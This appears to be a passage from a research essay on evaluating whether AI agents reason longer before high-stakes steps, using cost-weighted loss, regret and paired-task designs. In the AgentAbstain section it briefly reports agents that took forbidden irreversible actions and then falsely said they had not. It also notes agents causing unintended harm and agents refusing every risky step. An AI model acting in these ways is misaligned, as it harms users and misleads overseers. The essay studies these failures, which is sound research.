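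Dong, Hu and colleagues (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026) found the same pattern in models deciding whether to act at all. On a benchmark of when to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. Accuracy alone would suggest that both models need the same improvement.

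To measure the two properties on one scale, they built a test called FlipAct, with 1,880 questions about physical situations. A question might describe a very dry room and ask whether using a humidifier is wise. Three related questions swap the humidifier for an industrial dehumidifier, the dry room for a dangerously wet one, or both. All four need the same knowledge about the tools, and the answer depends on the state of the room. A rule computes how much closer the tool brings the room to normal:

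$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|$$

Here *v* is the distance from normal, δ is the direction the tool pushes, and μ is how strongly it pushes. The humidifier adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry, so Δ*U* is +2. In a room three steps too wet, Δ*U* is −2. The right answer is yes when Δ*U* is above zero. The slope of a model's yes-rate against Δ*U* gives its sensitivity, and the point where the fitted curve crosses one half gives its criterion.

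The researchers tested 44 open models, nearly all with reasoning switched off. Within a model family, sensitivity generally rose with size, but the criterion did not. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, with the same number of parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well, 18 were conservative. For a few models, this conservatism was mostly a preference for the word "No", which the researchers found by reversing the questions so that "No" meant acting.

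The criterion could also be moved without changing sensitivity. Adding a fixed direction to Mistral-24B's internal state while it answered raised its rate of tool calls from 37% to 55% on the tool-calling benchmark and lowered its accuracy by about three points. Training four models to imitate copies of themselves altered in this way moved their criteria towards acting. Their sensitivity did not change significantly, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of them. Training on the correct answers did raise sensitivity, and accuracy on unseen FlipAct questions rose by 17 to 24 points, but that gain did not carry over to other benchmarks.

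FlipAct tests agents' decisions about whether to act, not whether to reason first, so it doesn't show how well they choose where to deliberate. But it suggests how to respond to low recall. If an agent's criterion is high, a higher effort setting may make it reason at more of the dangerous steps, though with more false alarms. If its sensitivity is low, the agent needs better information about consequences, such as the retention policy, or training in using that information.

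The models also responded to the sign of Δ*U* but not to its size, and none answered yes reliably more often at +3 than at +1. An agent's trigger might likewise fire as often at a 10-hour step as at a 100-hour one, and a single cut-off for "high-stakes" would hide this. Researchers can check for it by reporting how often the trigger fires at each severity level.

### What a miss and a false alarm cost

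How readily a trigger should fire depends on the cost of each kind of error. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule, which is to choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. For a trigger, let *P* be the probability that the step is high-stakes, *C_FP* the cost of a false alarm and *C_FN* the cost of a miss. Firing risks a loss of (1 − *P*)·*C_FP*, and not firing risks *P*·*C_FN*. The trigger should fire when

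$$P > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

which is how *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) writes Elkan's cut-off. If the two errors cost the same, the cut-off is 50%, and it falls as misses become more expensive.

Suppose extended reasoning takes 2,000 tokens, worth 0.2 hours at the price assumed earlier, so a false alarm wastes 0.2 hours. Suppose also that at a high-stakes step it lowers the chance of a 100-hour mistake from 5% to 1%. That saves 4 hours on average, so a miss loses 3.8 hours after subtracting the 0.2 hours for tokens. The trigger should therefore fire at any step whose chance of being high-stakes is above 0.2/(0.2 + 3.8), or 5%.

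The full 100 hours overstates the expected loss from a miss, because most dangerous steps go right even without extended reasoning, and some go wrong with it. Using 100 hours would lower the cut-off to 0.2%, and the agent would reason at length at almost every step.

These figures also show that low precision can be acceptable. The trigger with a precision of 0.08 fired 108 times in 1,000 steps, which took 21.6 hours, and its nine hits saved 36 hours. At these rates, firing saves more time than it takes on average as long as precision is above 5%.

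Steps with different consequences need different cut-offs, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a separate cut-off for each case. If a mistake would lose 10 hours and reasoning lowers the chance of a mistake by the same four percentage points, the saving is only 0.4 hours and the cut-off rises to 50%. If a mistake would lose one hour, the saving is less than the cost of the tokens, so the trigger should never fire.

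The rule needs probabilities, and *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that scores that only rank cases are not enough. Reasoning lengths and severity classes only rank cases, but researchers can turn classes into probabilities by counting how many tasks in each predicted class have a high reference label. In the results from He and colleagues, 46% of the tasks predicted high had a high reference label, as did 3% of those predicted medium and none of those predicted low. With a 5% cut-off, the trigger should therefore fire only at tasks predicted high. If reasoning saved 8 hours at a dangerous task instead of 4, the cut-off would be 2.5%, and the trigger should fire at tasks predicted medium too.

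Those percentages hold only for a similar mix of tasks; on Multi-SWE-bench mini, a prediction of "high" was right 16% of the time. An alternative that doesn't use the probabilities is to try every possible cut-off on a validation set and keep the one with the lowest total cost. That set needs enough high-stakes steps for the total to be meaningful.

### What counts as a correct trigger

So far, a trigger has counted as correct if the step was high-stakes. Another definition counts it as correct if deliberation would have improved the action. The two definitions give different results for some steps.

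| Step | High-stakes? | Would deliberation improve the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups after misreading the policy | Yes | Yes, if it leads the agent to reread the policy |
| Delete files that a person has already confirmed are obsolete | Yes | Almost never |
| Write the clean-up script | No | Often |
| Delete the build cache | No | Almost never |

*CHILL-Harness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition close to the second. Before each step, the system predicts whether an agent should Skip further deliberation, do a Light version, or do a Full one that considers more alternatives. The training labels come from records of finished runs. A step gets Skip if the agent's own plan was sufficient or more planning would have produced nothing useful, and Light if a few quick checks were enough. It gets Full only if a broader search materially improved the choice, rescued a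 stalled run or prevented a high-risk action. If several options preserve success, the step gets the one with the least deliberation. The severity of a possible mistake therefore affects the labels only through the criterion about high-risk actions.

The paper doesn't report precision or recall for these predictions, but it does test a version that always chose Full when it could. Full deliberation changed the agent's plan in 3.5% of 3,708 calls on SWE-bench Verified and 3.9% of 4,234 calls on Terminal-Bench 2.0. If deliberating counts as correct only when the plan changes, always deliberating has a precision below 4% on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, this version used 27.4 million more tokens than the selective system, or roughly 210,000 for each changed plan.

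On GAIA, a set of research questions, full deliberation changed the plan in 76.1% of 2,615 calls, but its success rate was 27.7%, compared with 71.3% for the selective system. A changed action is not necessarily better, so a label based only on whether the action changed would have counted most of those harmful interventions as correct.

Even a label based on improvement can mislead if it looks at one run at a time. Suppose an agent would get 1 in 20 backup deletions wrong without deliberating, and deliberating would catch every mistake. A researcher who counts deliberation as correct only when it catches a mistake will report a precision of 5%. But nobody could have known beforehand which deletion would go wrong, and if each mistake loses 100 hours, deliberating before all 20 was worth it. The label should record the expected improvement at that kind of step, which takes many replays to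 estimate.

The first definition suits the question of whether an agent reasons more where mistakes have worse consequences, because its labels are the same for every agent. However, it counts a short, correct response to a confirmed deletion as a miss, so high-stakes steps where the right action was obvious are worth reporting separately. The second definition better suits a developer deciding where to use tokens, if it weights each improvement by how serious the consequences are. Without that weight, an improvement on the clean-up script would count as much as one on the backups.

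### Counting both errors with paired tasks

An agent can get perfect recall by always reasoning at length, or avoid all false alarms by never doing so, so neither measure is enough alone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) handle the same problem in *AgentAbstain*, which tests whether agents know when not to act. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments such as email and banking. In one task of each pair the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change to the request, the tools or the environment means that it should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so always acting and always refusing both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *p* passes a pair with probability *p*(1 − *p*), at most 25%.

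The 17 models tested got, on average, 80.6% of the tasks that called for action right but only 59.1% of those that called for restraint. The best paired score was 59.5%, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. In signal detection terms, the two have similar sensitivity, but Gemini is more ready to act. This reading is rough because an agent can also fail a task that calls for action by acting but doing the task badly.

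Models refused about as often on state-changing tasks (63.0% of responses) as on tasks that only asked for information (62.0%), and chance could explain the difference. This comparison doesn't test severity directly, since many state-changing actions are minor, but an agent that responded to consequences would probably have refused at different rates.

In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have held back, it carried out the critical action and then claimed it hadn't. Some models, for example, cancelled a flight before identifying a contradiction in the instructions for rebooking it. A study of deliberation should likewise count reasoning that comes after the damage as a miss, however long it is.

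Researchers could write pairs of steps in which one small change makes a mistake far more serious. An agent would pass a pair if it reasoned at length before the dangerous version and briefly before the harmless one. Precision depends on the share of steps that are high-stakes, which is always half in this test. Researchers should therefore take only recall and the false-alarm rate from the test, then use them to calculate precision with the share of high-stakes steps in real logs.

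## Scoring by the cost of the errors that remain

Recall treats too little reasoning before the retention change and too little before the backup deletion as equal misses, although a mistake in the deletion takes ten times as long to repair. Recall also goes up when the agent reasons at length without preventing any errors. A score based on the errors that remain after the agent has reasoned avoids both problems, but it requires an estimate of how likely the agent is to get each step wrong.

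### Loss and regret in the disk-space run

The cost-weighted loss of a run adds up, over its steps, the chance of an error times its consequence:

$$L(t) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(t_i)$$

As before, *w* is in repair hours and *t* in reasoning tokens. The sum gives the right average even if mistakes tend to occur together, because averages add whether or not events are independent. When the consequences of steps overlap, as with reading the policy and deleting the backups, researchers first have to divide the hours between the steps.

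A weak model will have a high loss however it uses its tokens. Regret isolates the part that comes from the allocation, by subtracting the lowest loss that the same number of tokens could have achieved:

$$R(t) = L(t) - \min_{t':\ \sum t'_i = \sum t_i} L(t')$$

The table applies both measures to the disk-space run. Every step has the exponential error curve from before, *p(t)* = 0.2·e^(−*t*/500), and every allocation uses 4,160 tokens. With no reasoning, the expected loss would be 22.7 hours.

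| Allocation | Expected loss (hours) | Regret (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| The agent's ten token counts in random order (average) | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Even split, 416 tokens per step | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| The agent's ten token counts, longest at the most severe steps | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Best split | 0.85 | 0 |

The rank correlation between severity and reasoning length was 0.28 for this agent, but its allocation was no better than assigning the same ten token counts to steps at random, and an even split was better than both. Additional tokens at a step reduce risk by less and less, so very uneven lengths waste tokens unless the long ones fall on severe steps.

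The order of the lengths matters far more here than their sizes. If the agent had used the same ten lengths but put the longest at the most severe steps, the regret would fall to about one hour. Swapping only the 700 tokens before the cache deletion with the 300 before the backup deletion would cut the loss to 6.6 hours.

The agent also does worse than the even split under other assumptions. With the S-shaped curve from the earlier comparison, the loss is 20.1 hours for the agent and 15.3 for the even split. If the backup deletion is ten times less likely to go wrong than the other steps, the losses are 2.8 and 2.0 hours, respectively.

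Hours of loss are hard to compare between a run on a hobby server and one on a payment system. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of single answers whose errors vary in severity, places each model's score between the worst and best possible scores on the same questions. On a similar scale for the agent, the worst use of the 4,160 tokens scores 0% and the best split scores 100%. The worst use is to put them all on one harmless step, which leaves a loss of 22.7 hours. The agent scores 46% and the even split 59%.

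In a real run, the minimum in the regret formula is an estimate, because nobody knows each step's error curve. The steps may also change with the level of effort. Sun and colleagues found that higher effort can change an agent's whole approach to a task, not just lengthen its reasoning.

### Upgrading the most serious tasks

He and colleagues used this kind of loss to compare ways of allocating computation across whole software tasks. Of the 16 public systems with recorded results on SWE-bench Lite, the four weakest served as the low-compute option and the four strongest as the high-compute option. Every strategy assigned a quarter of the tasks (75) to the high-compute option and the rest to the low-compute option. The loss weighted each failure 0, 1 or 2 by severity, and failing every task would give a total loss of 284.

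| Basis for choosing the 75 tasks | Loss | Success on high-consequence tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, from the systems' actual failures | 268.25 | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| Random choice | 231.20 | 19.4% | 18.0% |
| Difficulty, predicted from the problem report | 224.00 | 29.0% | 18.1% |
| Consequence, predicted by Claude | 220.50 | 36.9% | 17.4% |
| Consequence, predicted by Qwen | 209.75 | 51.1% | 18.4% |
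| Consequence, from labels made with the correct fix | 205.75 | 58.5% | 18.7% |
| Predicted consequence times actual gain | 186.00 | 50.6% | 27.4% |

Choosing tasks by Qwen's predictions raised success on the high-consequence tasks from 19.4% to 51.1%, but overall success hardly changed because success on minor tasks fell.

The main result is a loss 21.8% lower than that from choosing the tasks that most systems had failed. That baseline is weak because the strongest systems also fail many of those tasks, and all 1,000 random draws had a lower loss than it did. The reduction is 9.3% relative to the random average and 6.4% relative to choosing by predicted difficulty. The improvement over random selection is still unlikely to be luck, since 95% of the random draws had losses between 224.0 and 238.2, a range entirely above this result.

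The weights come from Qwen's own labels, and with Claude's predictions the loss was only 4.6% below the random average.

The last row approximates the best possible choice by ranking tasks by the product of consequence and gain. No deployed system could use this method, because it relies on gains calculated from the results. Using the fix-based labels instead of Qwen's predictions lowers the loss further, to 179.75. Relative to that loss, random choice has a regret of about 51 and Qwen's predictions have a regret of 30, so the predictions close roughly two-fifths of the gap. The 179.75 figure is somewhat too low, because the researchers used the same results to choose the tasks and to score the choice. When they split the systems in half to separate the two, the method's advantage shrank by 6 to 7 percentage points.

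Upgraded tasks in this experiment went to a better system rather than to the same system with more computation, so He and colleagues repeated it with a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent on 127 tasks. Each strategy gave eight attempts to some tasks and one to the rest, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The loss was 102.00 when ranking tasks by difficulty, 91.92 when choosing them at random and 83.00 when ranking them by predicted consequence. Ranking by predicted consequence therefore had an 18.6% lower loss than ranking by difficulty, but this advantage fell to 8.7% when a stricter model judged which attempts had succeeded.

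They varied the number of attempts because longer thinking budgets had not reliably helped on these tasks. The result supports giving more computation to serious tasks, but it doesn't show that longer reasoning would have had the same effect. Extra attempts also suit software repairs better than steps such as a deletion, which the agent can't retry.

### Conditions where consequence is a poor guide

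Ranking tasks by consequence can help only if consequences differ. He and colleagues measure this by the share of the total weight that falls on the heaviest quarter of tasks. That share would be 25% if all tasks weighed the same, but it was 42% on SWE-bench Lite with Qwen's labels. DeepSeek's stricter labels made the weights more equal, and the advantage of ranking over random choice fell to 4.1%. On 140 database tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the advantage was 2.8% with Qwen's labels and disappeared with DeepSeek's.

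The extra computation also has to improve results. On 150 financial questions from the FinQA dataset, the reasoning model o4-mini was right 64.2% of the time and the cheap model 66.2%, so it made almost no difference which questions went to o4-mini.

On 150 competition problems from MATH, the mathematics set where harder problems gained more, the upgrade raised accuracy from 65.3% to 82.3%, and ranking by difficulty performed best. The researchers then assigned stakes to the problems independently of difficulty and widened the gap between the highest and lowest stakes. With a tenfold gap, ranking by consequence had a 6.5% higher loss than ranking by difficulty. Its loss was 3.2% lower with a thirtyfold gap and 20.2% lower with a thousandfold gap.

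A live test does not fit this pattern neatly. It used a stream of 300 FinQA and MATH questions, each with a declared stake of $10,000, $1 million or $10 million. Ranking questions by difficulty cut the loss by 32.7% relative to random choice, while ranking them by consequence cut it by 18.8%. Part of the gap may be because the difficulty strategy used the expensive models for 25.3% of questions and the consequence strategy for only 19.3%. Because the stakes vary so widely, a few failures on the $10 million questions could also decide the result.

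### A simulation of single steps

All of these experiments allocate computation between tasks. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, simulated the choice at every step of an agent's run. Their controller intercepts each tool call and either executes it directly or intervenes first. It estimates the chance *p̂* that the call is wrong and the consequence *ĉ* if it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and picks the option *m* with the lowest cost:

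$$J(m) = \gamma_m\,\hat p\,\hat c + \lambda\,k(m) + \mu\,q(m)$$

The multiplier γ is the share of the risk that remains after the intervention. The computing cost is *k*, the burden of interrupting a person is *q*, and λ and μ are the weights on *k* and *q*, respectively.

| Option | Share of risk that remains | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Execute directly | 1.00 | 0 |
| Verify first | 0.42 | 1.0 |
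| Try in a sandbox | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| Ask a person for approval | 0.04 | 2.2 |

Suppose λ is 0.02 and a call has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the consequence of a mistake is 0.05, the expected loss is 0.01 for executing directly and 0.024 for verifying, so the controller executes the call directly. If the consequence is 1, the expected loss is 0.2 for executing directly and 0.104 for verifying. Asking for approval has an expected loss of 0.052 plus a term for the person's time, so the controller asks unless that term is large. It allows sandboxing only for reversible changes, and approval only for irreversible calls with a high estimated consequence.

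The simulation covered 20 sets of 6,000 runs, with 20 actions per run. Of the actions, 58% only read data, 28% were reversible and 14% were irreversible. The table compares methods that use the same interventions and the same amount of compute. A run has a harmful side effect if at least one failed action has a consequence of 0.45 or more. Mean harm adds up the consequences of all failed actions in a run, so it is the cost-weighted loss calculated from actual errors instead of probabilities.

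| Basis for intervening | Task success | Runs with a harmful side effect | Mean harm per run | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 32.8% | 0.428 | 0% |
| Chance of error | 48.8% | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 43.5% | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Chance of error times consequence | 46.3% | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL's cost formula | 47.0% | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

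Compared with ranking by the chance of error, CASEL halved the share of runs with a harmful side effect. The two simple rankings that use consequence lowered that share further, but they interrupted people more often than CASEL did.

The best method also depends on the measure. Ranking actions by consequence alone produced the fewest harmful runs but more total harm than ranking by the product of consequence and the chance of error, probably because it left many error-prone, moderately serious actions unchecked. Every method that uses consequence completed fewer tasks than ranking by the chance of error alone, since task success counts trivial and serious mistakes equally.

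Most of CASEL's gain came from matching the intervention to the action. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only verification, 15.5% of CASEL's runs had a harmful side effect, compared with 19.25% when they ranked actions by the chance of error alone. Using consequence still helped, but by much less. This comparison is more relevant to reasoning, which is closer to an extra check than to a sandbox or a second person.

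Another variant gave each run a risk budget and applied extra scrutiny to every action once the budget ran out. This raised the share of harmful runs to 11.8%, because late in a run the controller used its interventions on low-risk actions.

The multipliers in the formula are assumptions, and the results depend heavily on them. When every intervention was half as effective, the share of CASEL's runs with a harmful side effect rose from 7.0% to 21.0%. Ranking by the chance of error was still worse, at 24.3%. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the order of the methods than for the size of any benefit, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

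### Measuring what extra reasoning gains at a step

The simulation uses an assumed value for how much a check helps, but researchers have to measure how much reasoning helps. *Late but Valuable* (2026), a study of the value of reasoning under deadlines, points out that harder decisions may both need more thinking and offer more to gain, so comparing steps with long and short reasoning isn't a reliable way to measure this.

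The method in *PORA* avoids this by comparing two continuations from the same state. It restores the files, the conversation, the remaining token budget and the random state at one step. One copy of the agent then gets a short reasoning allowance for that step and the other a long one, 128 and 1,024 tokens in most of the experiments. Both copies follow the same policy until the task ends, and the difference in final quality is the measured gain:

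$$q_i = Y_{\text{long},i} - Y_{\text{short},i}$$

The method also records the difference in total processing, because longer reasoning can offset the processing it uses by preventing repairs later. The method suits an agent's steps better than checking whether the next action was right. If longer reasoning at step 3 of the disk-space run leads the agent to read the second page of the policy, the benefit appears only at step 8.

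*Y* in these experiments measures how well the agent did the task, so preventing a lost database counts no more than preventing any other failure. Replacing it with the total loss *L* at the end of the run gives the quantity that a cost-weighted allocation needs:

$$G_i = E[L \mid s_i, \text{short}] - E[L \mid s_i, \text{long}]$$

The result is in hours and already includes the consequence, so researchers should not multiply it by *w* again.

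A single pair of runs gives little information about this average. If longer reasoning cuts the chance of a wrong deletion from 5% to 1%, both copies will get the same result in 94% of pairs. *PORA* ran each branch only once, and in one round of data collection for an app-using agent, eight of the ten pairs tied on quality. Its controller, a small network that uses the run so far to predict the gain, had very little to learn from in that setting.

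On programming problems, where the controller had 2,397 examples, training it on the measured gains did help. The agent solved 93 of 126 problems with this controller, but only 83 when the researchers trained the controller on the same gains shuffled between states. When always given the longest allowance, the agent solved 92 but used twice as many tokens. Earlier attempts to predict gain from a task's description alone had failed, and the controller may have done better because its input included which public tests the agent's program had passed.

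The evidence from the memory tasks is weaker. On one set of 155 questions, the controller scored 81.3%, compared with 74.8% for always using long reasoning. But the questions came from only five scenarios, and after allowing for that, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. With two other models, the differences between the allocation methods were mostly smaller.

Like the replays that measure stakes, this method needs a copied environment, and *PORA* used synthetic cases for the memory tasks for that reason.

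### The choice of weights

Calculating a loss from severity classes requires assigning a number to each class. He and colleagues tried five sets of numbers, and the advantage of Qwen's predictions over random choice was more than three times as large with the most favourable set as with the least favourable.

| Weights for low, medium and high | Loss, random choice | Loss, predicted consequence | Reduction |
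|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 482.0 | 454.5 | 5.7% |
| 0, 1, 2 | 231.2 | 209.8 | 9.3% |
| 1, 2, 5 | 551.5 | 497.5 | 9.8% |
| 1, 3, 10 | 888.8 | 771.8 | 13.2% |
| 0, 1, 5 | 337.2 | 274.2 | 18.7% |

The weights also determine the best allocation. If the severity labels in the disk-space run (0 to 3) served directly as weights, the best split would give 1,202 tokens to the backup deletion instead of 2,444. That split loses 2.3 repair hours, nearly three times the minimum. With the labels as weights, the agent would still do worse than an even split.

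Lei and colleagues derive weights from comparisons instead of assigning them to classes. Model judges saw four questions at a time and picked the one where a failure would have the worst consequences and the one where it would have the mildest. A Bradley–Terry model, which is a standard way to turn such choices into scores, then assigns each item a score *s* so that the chance of judging item *i* worse than item *j* is

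$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

Pairwise comparisons give every item a position on a continuous scale. But the scores reflect how consistently judges prefer one item to another, not how many hours a failure takes to repair, and researchers still have to choose how to convert them to hours. When judges compare an agent's steps, researchers could include a few with known repair times and use them to calibrate the scale.

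### Dominant steps and rare harms

The backup deletion accounts for 87% of the agent's loss in the disk-space run. If the agent made no other mistakes, its loss would fall only from 12.7 to 11.0 hours. A cost-weighted score should show this, but the score is then only as reliable as the error estimate and severity label for that one step. Reporting the loss both with and without the most severe step is therefore useful.

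Rare mistakes are a problem for any score that counts only the mistakes that occur. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that loses 100 hours in one run out of 200, for an average loss of half an hour per run. A test of 200 runs has a 37% chance of containing no such mistake, and the agent would appear perfect. Estimating the rate to within half its true value takes about 3,000 runs. An 80% chance of distinguishing this agent from one that makes the mistake twice as often requires about 4,700 runs of each. Even after 300 runs without a mistake, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, so the average loss could still be up to an hour per run.

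Replaying the dangerous steps is far cheaper than repeating whole runs. For a fixed number of replays, the most precise estimate of the total loss comes from giving each step a share in proportion to

$$w_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

In the disk-space run, 88% of the replays would go to the backup deletion. But replays from one saved state cover only one way of reaching the step, so the replays need to start from several states, including some where the agent has misread the policy.

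### Figures to report beside the loss

An agent can lower its loss by reasoning more at every step, so a report of the loss should include the number of tokens the agent used. Comparing that loss with the loss from splitting the same number of tokens evenly across steps shows whether the allocation itself helped.

Evaluations should report task success alongside the loss because a good score on either can hide a failure on the other. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests whether coding agents cause unintended harm during harmless tasks. Leading agents completed over 95.1% of the tasks on average, but only 37.0% of their runs were both successful and safe. Conversely, an agent that refuses every risky step will have a very low loss, even if it fails many of its tasks.

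Researchers therefore have to penalize refusals and requests for approval, or at least count them. Lei and colleagues apply a fixed penalty when a model refuses a question it had enough information to answer, and give credit when it declines one that has no definite answer. Under this scoring, more reasoning did not always help. Turning reasoning on raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy on answerable questions from 60.5% to 73.7%, but the share of unanswerable questions it declined fell from 82.1% to 57.6%, and its overall score fell from 0.748 to 0.691. GPT-5.6 Luna's score rose from 0.699 to 0.732 at the highest reasoning setting they tested.

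The scoring also needs a stated rule for what happens if the agent doesn't act in time. *Late but Valuable* rescored recorded answers from models that had to accept or reject samples, treating late answers as acceptances. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, this change alone lowered the value of thinking relative to a fast mode from −0.025 to −0.222 in one run and from +0.025 to −0.265 in a repeat.

An average loss can also hide how the harm is distributed, so a report should include the error rate at each severity level. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Jason Wang (2026) scored the factual errors of 21 open models from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions. For each extra point of severity, the number of errors at least that severe fell by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral, so a larger share of DeepSeek's errors were serious. Model judges found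 such differences in 31 of the 210 pairs of models. The paper emphasises a higher count of 85 based on human ratings, but people rated only about 35 answers for each of 15 models, so the lower figure is safer. The model rankings also changed a great deal when Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, which is another reason to publish the counts at each level.

The same breakdown helps when researchers pool results from several agents. In tests by Owiredu-Ashley, the severity grades showed that all the harmful behaviour came from one model, a pattern that the combined attack-success rate had hidden.

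## Telling real consequence from alarming words

An agent can do well on correlation, precision and recall without responding to consequences, because alarming words often accompany real danger. Suppose 100 steps out of 1,000 are high-stakes, and 80 of those contain a cue such as "delete", "production", a large sum of money or a warning in the prompt. Such cues also appear in 90 of the 900 low-stakes steps. An agent that reasons at length whenever it meets a cue, and hardly at all otherwise, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The rank correlation between its reasoning and the stakes is 0.56, more than twice the highest value that He and colleagues measured in a real model.

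In the disk-space run, this agent would reason too much before force-deleting the build cache (step 7), which sounds dangerous but is harmless, and too little before reading the backup policy (step 3), which sounds routine but determines whether the backups survive. Deleting the backups (step 8) is as dangerous as it sounds, so the agent would look careful there. It is unclear how often wording matches consequences in real work. The keyword rule that He and colleagues tried matched people's severity labels only weakly, so a cue-driven agent might do worse on their tasks than in this example.

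Reacting to words is sensible when an agent has no other information. In the invented log, 47% of the steps with a cue are high-stakes, compared with 2.4% of the steps without one. If extended reasoning is worthwhile whenever the chance of high stakes is above 5%, as it is under the earlier assumptions, an agent that knew only the words should reason at length before every alarming command. The agent is at fault when it has already read something that shows whether the step is high-stakes and still goes by the words. A fair test therefore has to include the facts about consequences in the agent's history.

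### Four versions of one step

Researchers can separate the effect of alarming words from the effect of real consequences by writing the same step in four versions, pairing alarming or neutral wording with a serious or minor consequence. Suppose the agent has to remove files older than 90 days from a folder, and the likely mistake is to remove some newer ones. Earlier in the run, it read an inventory that lists how many other copies of the folder exist. If there are none, a mistake loses 100 hours of work, but if there are two, someone can restore the files in six minutes.

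| | No other copy (100 hours) | Two other copies (0.1 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming words** | Force-delete files in "production-backups" | Force-delete files in "production-backups" |
| **Plain words** | Tidy files in "archive-b" | Tidy files in "archive-b" |

Changing one digit in the inventory changes the consequence without adding any alarming words. The files, the dates, the rule for choosing them, the length of the history and the correct action all stay the same.

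All four versions also have to be equally difficult. In *GIM* (2026), a test that combines several kinds of reasoning, average token use rose roughly exponentially with question difficulty for essentially every model. If the version with no other copy also required one more date comparison, that comparison could explain longer reasoning there. Researchers can run all four versions with reasoning switched off and check that the error rates are about equal.

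The analysis estimates two effects and their interaction:

$$\log t = \alpha + \beta_C\,C + \beta_W\,W + \beta_{CW}\,C\,W + \varepsilon$$

Here *C* is +½ when a mistake would be serious and −½ when it would be minor, and *W* is +½ for alarming words and −½ for plain ones. Changing the mistake from minor to serious, with the wording fixed, multiplies the length of the agent's reasoning by exp(β_C). Changing the wording from plain to alarming, with the consequence fixed, multiplies it by exp(β_W).

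Suppose an agent uses these numbers of tokens on average:

| | Serious | Minor |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarming words** | 800 | 700 |
| **Plain words** | 220 | 200 |

The consequence ratio is 1.12 and the wording ratio is 3.57. In the log of 1,000 steps, this agent would average 684 tokens at high-stakes steps and 250 at low-stakes ones. A researcher with only the log would conclude that the agent reasons 2.7 times as much when the stakes are high, but the consequence itself increases reasoning by only 12%.

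Any report should give both ratios together with the four averages. An agent that uses 800 tokens when the words are alarming and the stakes are high, and 200 in the other three cases, has a ratio of 2 for both effects. The ratios don't show that the agent never responds to a serious consequence described in plain words. The interaction β_CW does, because it is log 4 for this agent and would be zero if the two effects added up on the logarithmic scale.

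When the history contains the facts, the wording ratio should be near 1. The right consequence ratio, like the ideal length of reasoning, depends on the error curve and the price of tokens. Researchers should also report the error rate in each version.

If repeated runs of one version vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log tokens, about 40 runs of each version give an 80% chance of detecting a 25% effect. Those runs cover only one scenario, so a study needs dozens of scenarios and should resample whole scenarios to estimate uncertainty. It should also test each cue separately, because an agent may ignore the word "production" and still react strongly to a large sum of money.

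### Experiments that change the stakes

Published experiments cover parts of this design, and the most direct study of reasoning length is *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026). Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues asked people and 21 language models to act as a manager who assigns projects to a human worker or an AI system. Each project came with the difference in expected accuracy between the two and a score for how much the human would enjoy the work. In one experiment, each of 315 projects appeared in three versions, labelled low, medium and high stakes, and each model answered every version 40 times.

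Ten of the models reported their reasoning tokens. To compare models that typically use different amounts, the researchers divided each model's median count for each project by its overall median. Nine of the ten used fewer tokens when the stakes were high than when they were low, and Gemini 4 used more. The paper shows the amounts as colour maps, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size. People in the Nairobi experiment, by contrast, took longer when the bonus was larger.

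Shorter reasoning at high stakes is not necessarily a failure, because the decision may have been easier. As the stakes rose, every model gave more weight to accuracy relative to enjoyment, and at high stakes five models always chose the more accurate worker when the two conflicted. A manager who cares only about accuracy just has to see which worker is better. The stakes label therefore made the decision easier as well as more important, a problem that a fixed-difficulty design avoids. A cleaner comparison would use only projects where the more accurate worker is also the better choice for enjoyment, so that the stakes don't change the answer.

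This experiment also used the same label as both the cue and the consequence. The instructions said only that high stakes meant a very important project, and described no loss. The result therefore shows how models respond to being told that something matters. They might respond differently to evidence of a possible loss, such as an inventory that lists no other copies.

The models' choices changed a lot with the label, even though most of the models reasoned less. People needed about three points of enjoyment to offset one point of accuracy at low stakes and about six at high stakes. For most models, that shift was several times larger. Reasoning length is therefore an incomplete measure of whether a model responds to the stakes.

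Higher stakes can also change an agent's action when they shouldn't. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested 12 models on professional dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality. The low-stakes and high-stakes versions fell on the same side of the relevant professional rule, so the right action was the same in both. Three model judges rated the answers as appropriate 93.7% of the time at high stakes and 83.4% at low stakes. The gap was between 9 and 11 points with each judge.

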